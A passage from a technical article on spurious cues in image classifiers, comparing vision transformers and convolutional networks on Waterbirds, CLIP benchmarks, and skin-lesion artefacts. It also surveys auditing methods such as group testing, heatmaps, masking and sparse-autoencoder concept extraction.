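| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 78.7% |

With the larger pretraining set, ViT-B/16 beat the best convolutional network by 8.8 points with fewer than half as many parameters. With the smaller set, DeiT-B was 15.7 points behind the largest BiT model. Ghosal and colleagues concluded in the preprint that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks after large-scale pretraining but less robust without it.

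The consistency scores weaken the first half of that conclusion, because ViT-B/16 leads the largest BiT model by only one point. Consistency counts only birds that the network recognised on the first background, so part of the ViT's lead in worst-group accuracy may come from recognising birds better in general.

The journal version undercuts the second half. It replaces DeiT with DeiT-III, a later version with strong augmentation in pretraining, and its main comparison adds two more families: Swin, a transformer that computes attention inside local windows, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. An appendix tests two further transformer families, the Robust Vision Transformer and the Pyramid Vision Transformer, with ImageNet-1k pretraining only. These are the worst-group accuracies of the largest model of each family in the main comparison:

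| Model | Type | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | Transformer | 69.6% | 82.5% | 12.9 |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 61.7% | 87.5% | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 66.1% | 76.7% | 10.6 |
| BiT-R50x3 | Convolutional | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |

Among models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, a transformer now has the highest score. DeiT-B and DeiT-III-Base are transformers of about the same size, pretrained on the same dataset, but their scores differ by 25 points. The low DeiT scores therefore can't be a general property of transformers pretrained on little data.

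Augmentation during fine-tuning can also affect two architectures in opposite ways. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, raised the worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Small from 76.2% to 77.6% but lowered that of BiT-M-R50x1 from 75.1% to 40.8%. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions, improved both, to 81.2% and 78.7% respectively. The transformer therefore appears far more robust when both models are fine-tuned with CutMix, but leads by only 2.5 points with RandAugment.

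Training length is another confound. The preprint lists 2,000 fine-tuning steps for ViT-B/16, 1,000 for the smaller ViTs and 500 for the BiT models, with 512 images per step. That is about 214, 107 and 53 passes through the training set. Since longer fine-tuning helped on minority images in the preprint's experiment, the BiT models might have benefited from more steps.

Model size helps only with enough pretraining. The largest model is the best in all five families pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It is not the best in any of the seven families pretrained on ImageNet-1k across the two versions, although the gaps there are often small enough to be noise. A possible reason is that larger networks memorise more easily. Ghosal and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that growing a network well beyond the size at which it reaches zero training error can hurt performance on minority groups.

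The pretrained features gave ViTs no advantage. When Ghosal and colleagues trained a linear probe on frozen features, ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT model both reached 68.3% worst-group accuracy. ViT-S/16 reached 35.9%, compared with 62.1% for the BiT model nearest in size. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the small ViTs, because their final vectors are shorter and the probe could not fit the training set. Still, full fine-tuning added 21 points for ViT-B/16 and only 12 for the largest BiT model, so the ViT's lead arose during fine-tuning, and an auditor shouldn't expect it to carry over to a probe.

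Another test in the study strongly favours ViTs. Ghosal and colleagues showed the fine-tuned networks landscapes with no bird in them and checked whether a confidence score could separate these from bird images. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is chance, ViT-B/16 reached 91.0% and the BiT models between 59.0% and 63.4%. The BiT models, which are convolutional, were apparently about as confident on landscapes without birds as on images of birds.

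### Does attention find the bird?

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/16 is robust because of global attention, which lets each patch use information from any other. They used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, to mark the patches that received the most attention. In the images they show, ViT-B/16 attends most to the bird's beak, claws and plumage, even when a waterbird is on land. The much less robust ViT-Ti/16 attends most to the background when it doesn't match the bird.

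These maps fit the accuracy figures, but they come from selected images and show where attention goes, not whether the prediction depends on it. In the preprint, Ghosal and colleagues also intervened on attention at test time. They blocked each patch from attending to patches beyond a certain distance but let the class token attend to everything. As they tightened the limit, ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy and consistency fell. At a distance of two, the model misclassified every image in the smallest group.

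The experiment is seriously flawed as evidence about architecture. The model was fine-tuned with unrestricted attention, so the mask made it compute with inputs unlike any it had adapted to. That alone might explain its failure on the hardest group. The journal version omits the experiment, and its Swin results suggest the opposite. Swin uses local windows from the start of training and reaches 87.5%, close to ViT-B/16.

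Changes to attention in training have had smaller effects. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) describes a ViT whose attention mechanism is modified to focus on objects. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy is on average just over two points higher than that of ViT-S/16.

Changing how a ViT summarises its patches and where its initial weights come from has a larger effect. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) tested their own CLIP model on Waterbirds with zero-shot classification. It recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water and 48.1% on land. They then trained a variant with the same ViT-B/16 design that starts from self-supervised weights (learned from images without labels) and replaces the class token with the maximum of each feature over all patches. This variant recognised 76.9% of waterbirds on water and 74.9% on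 land, reducing the gap from 32 points to 2. For landbirds, the gap fell from 33 points to 4.

Ranasinghe and colleagues changed the image weights, the text encoder's weights and the pooling at the same time, so their Waterbirds result can't isolate the effect of any one change. It does show that two models built on the same transformer can differ greatly in how much the background affects them.

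### Removing one patch at a time

A ViT accepts a sequence of any length, so an auditor can delete a patch outright instead of painting it grey. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to measure reliance on ImageNet photographs. They delete each of an image's 196 patch tokens in turn and record the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class:

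$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the confidence with all tokens present and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without token $k$. ImageNet comes with a hand-drawn box around each object. Kang and colleagues divide the largest drop outside the box by the largest drop inside it and call the ratio the maximum token spuriosity index. They compute a second index from the average drops. A value above 1 means the patches outside the box matter more.

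One comparison used three models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture but different training. The supervised model learned from labels. DINO learned without labels by matching its outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE did so by reconstructing missing patches. On 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the maximum index averaged 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The models ranked in the same order on the average index (0.54, 0.33 and 0.61). Since the architecture is the same, the differences come from training.

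On images that at least one model got wrong, the three were much closer, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. The index also found individual cues that nobody had labelled in advance, such as watermarks.

High values need checking by eye, because the box doesn't always outline the core features well. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest values include "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar". The ball may fill a single patch, and a photograph of a space bar looks much like one of a typewriter keyboard. When Kang and colleagues replaced the boxes with exact outlines for 12,419 images, most values changed by less than 0.05.

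A more basic limitation of deleting single patches is that a background usually fills many of them. If a hundred patches show a pond, deleting one may hardly change the model's confidence, even if the model depends on water. The method is good at finding a watermark in a corner but is likely to understate how much the model relies on a whole scene. To measure that reliance, the auditor would have to remove the background patches together.

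### Traces of the camera

Some cues are invisible to people. A photograph carries faint traces of its JPEG compression, resizing, lens and exposure, and these can vary with the subject. For example, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of birds and kitchens differ in their typical exposure times in a set of about 40 million captioned web images. If the waterbirds in a collection came from one photographer's camera and the landbirds from another's, a classifier could learn to distinguish them by the traces each camera leaves.

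To measure the effect, they classify each test image twice by its nearest neighbours among the training images. In one run, the training images of the correct class share the test image's JPEG settings, and in the other, those of the wrong classes do. The difference in accuracy shows how much the settings interfere with recognising the object.

Swin and ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to such traces than those pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The association between JPEG settings and class labels is also stronger in ImageNet-21k (0.067 compared with 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1). Both values are low and the training recipes differed slightly, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the stronger association caused the greater sensitivity.

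Stojnić and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. They recompressed the ImageNet-1k training images so that the JPEG settings predicted the class to a chosen degree, then trained new networks on them. The more strongly the settings predicted the class, the more they interfered with classification in a ResNet-50, a ViT-S/16 and a ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 also became more sensitive to resizing, which the researchers had not linked to the class.

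In an ordinary ResNet-50, the interference was modest, at 2.7 points for JPEG settings and 4.2 for resizing, in a setup designed to mislead the network. Adding colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion to the training images reduced the interference to 1.4 and 1.8 points, but also lowered accuracy by about one point. DINOv2 uses the same augmentations and is among the least sensitive of the large pretrained encoders.

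The pretraining set that made models less reliant on backgrounds also made them more sensitive to the camera, so anyone who calls a model "more robust" should specify the cue. Auditors whose images come from several cameras or websites should check whether the source varies with the label, even when the backgrounds are balanced.

### CLIP and animals in unusual places

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a benchmark of real photographs for testing whether zero-shot CLIP relies on backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the dataset as covering 45 kinds of animal photographed by users of the nature app iNaturalist. One part shows the animals in typical surroundings, and the other shows them in less common ones, such as grass for polar bears.

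Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models with different encoders and pretraining data all did worse on the uncommon backgrounds, while the same backgrounds had little effect on models trained on ImageNet labels. They also argue from theory that CLIP's training objective gives no extra protection against spurious cues. Larger models and better pretraining data did help.

The drop in accuracy probably overstates how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, note that the benchmark sorts photographs into an easy and a hard set by CLIP's accuracy, so the hard photographs may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. They group an image's patches into clusters, block attention to one cluster at a time, and measure how much the match between image and text falls. They count an error as background-driven if the clusters that matter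 most lie mainly outside the animal.

By this measure, CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the background accounted for only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the images in each set. The background would explain roughly 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Many of the other errors are confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The method could miss cases where the background causes the model to confuse two similar animals, so the true share may be higher.

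*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the criticism with a different technique, which isolates the object before classifying it. For two large CLIP models, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon backgrounds stayed at about 10% and 6% with or without isolation. If the background were the only cause of the gap, isolating the object should have shrunk it.

These results don't show that CLIP is robust to background changes. Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a benchmark in which an image-editing model places objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background. The zero-shot accuracy of the same CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, but some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. The editing model may have altered some of the objects, which would inflate the drop, but this is unlikely to explain why classes differ so much.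 An average over classes can hide the ones with large drops, which an auditor needs to find.

CLIP can appear more or less reliant on spurious cues than classifiers trained on ImageNet, depending on how the cues were collected. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is more robust than linear classifiers, and that larger CLIP models are more robust still. Its test images include 50 cues already known from ImageNet. CounterAnimal uses CLIP's errors to select its photographs, and finds CLIP less robust than the classifiers. A benchmark built from one model's failures tends to make other models look better.

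### Encoders from 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders score much higher on general tests of robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a linear probe on its largest model beats DINOv2 by 13 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing everyday objects in varied poses and settings. It also beats SigLIP 2, a recent relative of CLIP. An ObjectNet score does not separate the effect of the background from those of angle and pose, and it does not measure worst-group accuracy.

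The existing group results do not justify skipping the measurement. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* fits ordinary linear classifiers to four frozen encoders: a ResNet-50, a CLIP ViT, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. Across Waterbirds and CelebA, the classifiers' worst-group accuracy ranges from 20% to 84%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) proposes a method for making image-text models ignore backgrounds. On Waterbirds, the method's gains on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder were very similar to those in the paper's main experiments. In a vehicle-classification task, results for SigLIP 2 with a ViT encoder were consistent with those for a convolutional CLIP.

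Models that answer questions about images also depend on backgrounds. *SpurLens* (2025) tested whether several of them could tell if a Waterbirds image contained a waterbird, and all of them showed a significant performance gap between backgrounds. The paper warns that some errors may occur because the pasted birds look odd.

### What pretraining explains and architecture does not

Some researchers claim that ViTs resist spurious cues better than convolutional networks, and the best evidence for this is the ImageNet-21k comparison. Others claim that attention makes shortcuts easier because it can link a label to a signal anywhere in the image. Kang and colleagues make this second argument in their introduction, but they test only ViTs, so their results can't show that a convolutional network would do better. The low DeiT scores seemed to support the second argument until DeiT-III scored 25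 points higher.

Pretraining data affects worst-group accuracy more consistently than architecture does. The journal version of Ghosal and colleagues' study includes twelve models with both an ImageNet-1k and an ImageNet-21k version. Pretraining on the larger set, ImageNet-21k, raised worst-group accuracy in all twelve, by between 6 and 28 points and by 15 on average. Which architecture did better could depend on the pretraining set. Swin-Base beat ConvNeXt-B by 10.8 points after ImageNet-21k pretraining but lost to it by 4.4 after ImageNet-1k pretraining.

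Architecture may still matter. ViT-B/16 and Swin-Base have the two highest scores in the study, and every transformer tested with both pretraining sets gained at least 11 points from the larger one, while the ConvNeXt models gained 6 to 11. Transformers might benefit more from large pretraining sets, but the models also differ so much in augmentation and training length that the study can't show how much of the transformers' lead comes from their architecture.

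It is also unclear which property of the larger set reduces dependence on the background. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images and many more classes. In the linear model, either difference could raise $a$ by giving the network features that separate birds more clearly, which leaves less to gain from using the background during fine-tuning. None of these studies varied the two separately. An auditor can use a developer's account of the pretraining data to judge how likely a problem is, but only a test of the finished classifier can show whether it has one.

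## What accuracy tests and heatmaps miss, and the argument for auditing concepts

An auditor can test a finished classifier in at least six ways before release. The tests differ in what the auditor must have beforehand and in which cues they can find:

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Labelled images | Poor performance on images like the training set | Any cue that still predicts the label in the held-out images |
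| Accuracy by group | A label for the cue as well, and images of every group | The loss of accuracy when a known cue misleads | Cues that nobody has labelled |
| Clustering of errors | Labelled images, some of them misclassified | Features that many misclassified images share | Cues that cause no errors in the held-out images |
| Heatmaps | The model and an image | Where in the image the score comes from | What the model responds to there, and cues with no location |
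| Masking of image regions | The model and a way to choose regions | How much the score depends on a region | Which property of the region matters, and cues with no location |
| Concept-level audit | The model's activations, varied images and people to judge the concepts | Cues that nobody has listed, and the model's reliance on them | Concepts that the method fails to extract |

### Why held-out accuracy stays high

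Developers usually hold out a random part of the collection they train on, so the held-out images contain the groups in the same proportions as the training images. A cue therefore predicts the label about equally well in both sets. The rare groups that contradict the cue hardly affect average accuracy, however many images the developer holds out.

Relying on the cue can even raise the score. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on four versions of Waterbirds. Each had the same number of training images but a different share of birds on mismatched backgrounds. The group accuracies they report make it possible to calculate what a random held-out split would have shown, if 77% of the birds are landbirds as in the standard training set:

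| Birds on mismatched backgrounds | Accuracy on held-out images with the same mix | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 83% |
| 25% | 95.3% | 74% |
| 5% | 95.9% | 46% |
| 0% | 97.9% | 22% |

Across the four models, held-out accuracy rises by three points while worst-group accuracy falls by 61 points. A developer who chose among them by held-out accuracy would release the one with the lowest worst-group accuracy.

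### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

In medical imaging, held-out accuracy can leave out a group of patients with cancer. Researchers train cancer classifiers on the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Some of the photographs show a coloured patch, used for colour calibration, on the skin near the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found coloured patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

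A random split of these images contains no malignant lesion with a coloured patch, so held-out accuracy doesn't measure how the model performs on that group. Such a lesion could easily turn up in a clinic, where nobody knows the diagnosis when taking the photograph.

Nauta and colleagues therefore created the missing group. They trained a convolutional network, VGG16, then cut coloured patches out of benign images and inserted them beside 361 malignant lesions from the test set. The share of malignant lesions that the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. (These rates imply that about 78% of the lesions first classified correctly changed to benign. The paper gives 69.5%, which matches the drop over all the lesions.) The large drops disappeared when the researchers filled the same spots with artificial skin, so the coloured patches had caused them, not the loss of whatever lay underneath.

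The network also used the coloured patches to recognise benign lesions. When Nauta and colleagues replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin, false alarms rose from 0.1% to 21.2%.

ViTs did no better on this cue. Le and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, ViT-B/16 and DeiT, on ISIC images and inserted coloured patches into malignant test images. Both averaged 83% accuracy but reached only 16% and 12% in the worst group, compared with 22% to 42% for three convolutional networks. If the worst group was malignant lesions with patches, as it was for the ResNet-18, ViT-B/16's accuracy without the inserted images would be about 91%, roughly what a developer would have seen on an ordinary held-out set.

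### What errors and heatmaps reveal

An auditor who doesn't know the cue can start from the model's mistakes and look for something they share. If the misclassified waterbirds mostly stand in front of trees, the background is a likely cause. A related technique, slice discovery, searches for subsets of the data on which a model does badly. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes it as mainly useful when the attributes that define those subsets are unknown.

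The method works only if the relevant mistakes occur in the audit set. They cannot occur in the ISIC images, which include no malignant lesion with a coloured patch to misclassify. The cue may still cause false alarms on benign lesions without a patch, but an auditor would have to notice that these images all lack one.

A heatmap colours an image according to how much each region contributes to a class score, so it can be used even when the model makes no mistakes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, tests two common kinds by planting a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner of every training image of a car. A saliency map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the network's internal feature maps. On test images with the square, the strongest point fell on the square in 96% of saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM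 maps. On images without the square, the strongest point still fell in that corner in 56% of saliency maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

Grad-CAM does not always reveal a network's reliance on a cue when the image lacks that cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise sheep from images in which an artificial patch marked the class. The network misclassified a sheep without the patch, and Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep. An auditor would probably conclude from that heatmap that the network had used the right part of the image and made an ordinary error.

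Even an accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence is. A bright area on a mallard's head could reflect the shape of the bill, the green feathers or a sharp edge left by pasting the bird onto a new background. The heatmap also doesn't show whether the prediction would stay the same without that area, since other parts of the image may be enough to produce it. And some cues, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray, have no location to highlight.

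Combining many heatmaps can help show what the model responds to. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines them with segmentation maps, which divide an image into named regions. In its experiments, this exposed cues that occurred in only a small fraction of images and barely affected accuracy. But the method works only for things that a segmentation model can outline and name.

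### Masking groups of image patches

To find out whether a region matters, an auditor can remove it and run the model again. Agarwal and colleagues did this to CLIP on the CounterAnimal photographs, by blocking attention to one cluster of patches at a time. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), sets the attention scores for the cluster's tokens to minus infinity in every layer and head, before CLIP turns them into weights. For an image with $K$ clusters, let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the image and a text, and $s_k$ the similarity with cluster $k$ blocked. The importance of the cluster is

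$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s - s_j)}$$

Suppose the mallard photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "A photo of a waterbird." Blocking the duck lowers it to 0.21, blocking the water to 0.26 and blocking the reeds to 0.28. The three drops add up to 0.15, so the duck has an importance of 60%, the water 27% and the reeds 13%.

Agarwal and colleagues check these importances with a deletion test. They replace the most important pixels with random noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time, and track the model's accuracy over 100 steps. The area under the accuracy curve is small if the method has found the pixels CLIP needs. On ImageNet, CCI scores 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the best competing method, the gradient-based Grad-ECLIP. An insertion test starts from a blank image and reveals the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better, and CCI leads by 0.418 to 0.384. The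 largest difference is in finding the photograph that matches a caption, where CCI's deletion score for the top five results is 0.106, compared with 0.267 for Grad-ECLIP.

These scores are good evidence that CCI finds regions CLIP depends on. But CCI computes importance from the similarity to one text, while a zero-shot decision depends on the difference between the similarities to two. If blocking the water also lowers the similarity to "A photo of a landbird." from 0.27 to 0.23, the waterbird's lead remains 0.03. The water then has an importance of 27% but no effect on the decision. An auditor should instead measure how much blocking a region reduces the lead.

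Agarwal and colleagues also use CCI to show that accuracy is a poor guide to the cause of an error. Their COVAR benchmark adds 11 versions of each image with a changed background, for 396,000 images in total. They tested 18 CLIP-type models on it. OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder was right on 26.1% of images with a changed viewpoint and 25.0% of those with a changed object size. Although these scores are almost equal, the background accounted for 16.8% of the viewpoint errors and 33.9% of the object-size errors.

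CCI still doesn't identify the cue within a region. The auditor learns that the water mattered, but not whether CLIP responded to its colour, ripples or reflections. Agarwal and colleagues also need a separate segmentation model to outline the object before they can decide whether an error came from the background.

### Concept audits of medical images

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, look for cues by having a model put them into words. A vision-language model writes 16 descriptions of each unlabelled image. A separate CLIP model, which stays fixed, scores each description $c$ by how well it fits its own image $x$ compared with the other images in the batch:

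$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c^\top v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(t_c^\top v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's vectors for the description and the image, and the constant $\tau$ sets how much differences in similarity affect the score. "Close-up of skin" would score low on a skin-lesion image because it also fits all the other images. Training makes the vision-language model more likely to write higher-scoring descriptions, and ten rounds took 22 hours on eight GPUs.

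Xiang and colleagues trained the model on nature photographs and then applied it unchanged to 29,967 ISIC images. Without any information about artefacts, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". They used these concepts to flag 6,463 training images, removed them and retrained a linear probe on the rest. Of the flagged images, 95.5% were correctly flagged, and they included 83.4% of all the images with coloured patches. Inserting a coloured patch made the probe misclassify 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had got right without the patch before the filtering, and 59.9% after it.

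The result is less impressive than the list of concepts suggests. The model found the phrases by itself, but Xiang and colleagues needed to know the cue to choose which ones to filter on, because they checked how well the phrases picked out a part of the archive known to contain coloured patches. The filtered probe still fails on three lesions in five, perhaps partly because about 1,200 images with coloured patches, by the figures above, stayed in the training set.

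An audit can also start from the classifier's own activations. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) extends a framework called Reveal2Revise, whose four steps are to find a suspicious cue, represent it inside the model, correct the model, and test it again. The second step often involves fitting a direction $h$ that separates the activations $a(x)$ of images with the cue from those of images without it. All other images are then ranked by $h^\top a(x)$, which measures how strongly they show the cue. People inspect the top-ranked images, correct the cue labels, and fit the direction again.

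They tried the framework on four medical datasets, three of images and one of heart recordings (ECGs). Besides studying real artefacts, they planted one cue in a single class of each dataset. These are the results for a ViT-B/16 on the three image datasets before any correction:

| Task | Planted cue | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the cue in every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of skin lesion (ISIC2019) | Black circle in 20% of melanomas | 81% | 27% |
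| Disease in images of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir) | Timestamp in 10% of diseased cases | 93% | 42% |
| Enlarged heart in chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts | 80% | 25% |

When every X-ray was brighter, the ViT diagnosed an enlarged heart in 97% of the patients without one. Even an uncommon cue can cause this many errors, as long as it never appears in the other class.

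Pahde and colleagues find cues by clustering images according to the evidence the model uses. On a ResNet-50, clustering ordinary heatmaps exposed the black circles, which always lie in the same place, but not rulers, which can lie anywhere in the image. Clustering by how much each internal unit contributed to the prediction exposed both.

The same search had mixed results on ViTs. It separated the brightened X-rays clearly, although no single unit stood out as responding to brightness. For the timestamps, a method that sorts a class into typical patterns of evidence found no pattern centred on the cue, even though the model relied on it heavily and accuracy had fallen to 42%. A direction fitted to labelled examples separated images with and without timestamps almost perfectly, so the ViT did represent the cue and the search had missed it.

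Correcting the ViTs was harder than correcting the convolutional networks. The best method penalised the model for using the area of the image that contained the cue, and raised accuracy with the black circle from 27% to 59%. Three methods based on a concept direction reached at most 31%. One of them reduced the measured sensitivity to the concept to zero on all three datasets, but accuracy with the cue remained between 31% and 42%. Zero sensitivity along one direction therefore does not prove that the model has stopped using the cue.

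### The case for auditing before release

Li, Chen and colleagues, who present the toolbox ViSAE in *Inside the Visual Mind*, argue that people need to understand what drives a ViT's predictions before they can deploy it safely. Pahde and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues make related arguments about medical classifiers. Together, their reasoning comes to this:

1. A ViT can be accurate on average while relying on a spurious cue, which is where Li and colleagues begin.
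2. Held-out images that share the training correlation don't expose this reliance, as the results of Le and colleagues show.
3. The correlation may not hold in use. Nauta and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees coloured patches will appear only beside benign lesions in a clinic.
4. Developers cannot list every cue in advance, so Pahde and colleagues look for methods that need no prior knowledge of it.
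5. Examining a model's concepts can reveal unlisted cues and show whether predictions rely on them.
6. Finding a fault before release spares the people whom its errors would have harmed.
7. Developers should therefore audit a model's concepts before release when its errors could do serious harm.

The skin-lesion results support the first three steps well, for both ViTs and convolutional networks. The weakest step is the claim that a concept audit can reveal unlisted cues. Xiang and colleagues already knew the cue and used that knowledge to choose their concepts, and Pahde and colleagues' search missed the timestamps in a ViT. Many published successes involve cues that researchers had planted or already knew about.

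In a more promising case, Pahde and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions and found units that respond to a bluish tint, as well as a pattern of evidence based on reddened skin. Neither was among the artefacts they had set out to study. But they warn that unusual evidence can be medically valid, so a specialist has to judge whether such a concept is spurious.

Group testing is largely enough for a single known cue. For example, inserting coloured patches into malignant images measures the harm directly, without interpreting activations. A concept audit then adds little, except perhaps a way to correct the model.

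Group testing becomes harder with several cues. Skin-lesion photographs can contain coloured patches, rulers, ink markings, plasters, dark borders and hair. With two labels and six cues, each present or absent, there are 128 groups. If the 821 malignant test images that Le and colleagues used were spread evenly over the 64 malignant groups, each group would have about 13. An auditor could instead test one cue at a time, but this can miss cues when others predict the same label, as Alavi's experiment with cats and dogs showed.

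A concept audit can also supply the groups for a group test. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts such as "turtle shell", "beach" and "ocean" from images of sea turtles. A classifier's accuracy can then be compared on turtles with and without sand, without anyone labelling the sand by hand. The audit suggests which cues to test, and the group test measures their effect.

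The other objection is that varied data or retraining would be cheaper. Data matter a great deal, as the gains from larger pretraining sets showed, but variety in general doesn't guarantee protection against a particular cue. Agarwal and colleagues recommend carefully selected pretraining data, though their results give this only mixed support. On COVAR images with changed backgrounds, the background accounted for 15.7% of a ViT-L/14's errors when the model was pretrained on DataComp, a curated dataset, and 17.1% when it was pretrained on OpenAI's data. For the smaller ViT-B/32, the curated data did worse, with 23.6% of errors due to the background compared with 14.0% for OpenAI's data.

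Retraining on data without the cue is a stronger alternative, if the developer can get such data. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study of language models, compares the two approaches. Its classifier had to infer a person's profession from a biography, and in the training texts gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the features the model used and switched off those irrelevant to the task. The corrected classifier did as well as one trained on balanced texts. This result favours retraining when the developer has balanced data, because retraining works as well and needs no inspection. The audit is worth doing when the cases missing from the training data are rare, or when nobody knows which cue to balance.

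Models still need testing after they are retrained without a spurious cue. Nauta and colleagues replaced the coloured patches in their training images with artificial skin and retrained the network. It was nearly as accurate as before on ordinary test images, but inserting a coloured patch still lowered the share of malignant lesions it detected from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suspect that the retrained network responded unpredictably to the patches because it had never seen one in training.

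## Extracting and naming the concepts inside the model

A concept-level audit starts from the activations of the trained classifier. For the mallard photograph, ViT-Base produces 577 vectors of 768 numbers after every layer. The auditor first has to turn these vectors into a list of concepts short enough to read. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a large dictionary of directions from many activations. Training an SAE does not change the classifier.

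### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one entry of the dictionary, a direction in activation space. The matching number in $z$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains. The vector $b$ is roughly the average activation, $c$ sets a threshold for each entry, and $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero. Researchers call a dictionary entry a feature, and a feature counts as a concept only if a person can name what it responds to.

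Training adjusts the weights to minimise this loss over many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values in the code, which pushes most of them to zero. A Top-K SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest values. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares Top-K SAEs with three newer types. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so a crowded image can use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and a Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

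An example with a two-number activation shows what these rules do. Suppose the dictionary has three directions of length 1: water (0.8, 0.6), bill (0.6, −0.8) and forest (0, 1). A patch contains two units of water and one of bill, so its activation is (2.2, 0.4). Let $b$ and $c$ be zero, and let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each direction. Water gets 2.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.0, bill gets 1.0, and forest gets 0.4. The patch contains no forest, so the 0.4 is interference, which occurs because the forest direction overlaps with the other two.

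| Rule | Water | Bill | Forest | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest value | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.00 |
| Keep the two largest | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | (2.2, 0.4) | 0 |
| Keep all three | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | (2.2, 0.8) | 0.16 |
| L1 penalty with $\lambda = 1$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |

If $K$ is 1, the list omits the bill and the auditor sees only water. If $K$ is 3, the list includes a forest that isn't there. The L1 penalty picks the right two features but understates both, because training minimizes the sum of reconstruction error and penalty. That sum is 0 + 3 = 3 for the exact code and 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for the smaller values. Nobody knows in advance how many concepts a real patch contains, so an auditor should try several levels of sparsity and place the most trust in features that appear at all of them.

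### Settings for the autoencoder

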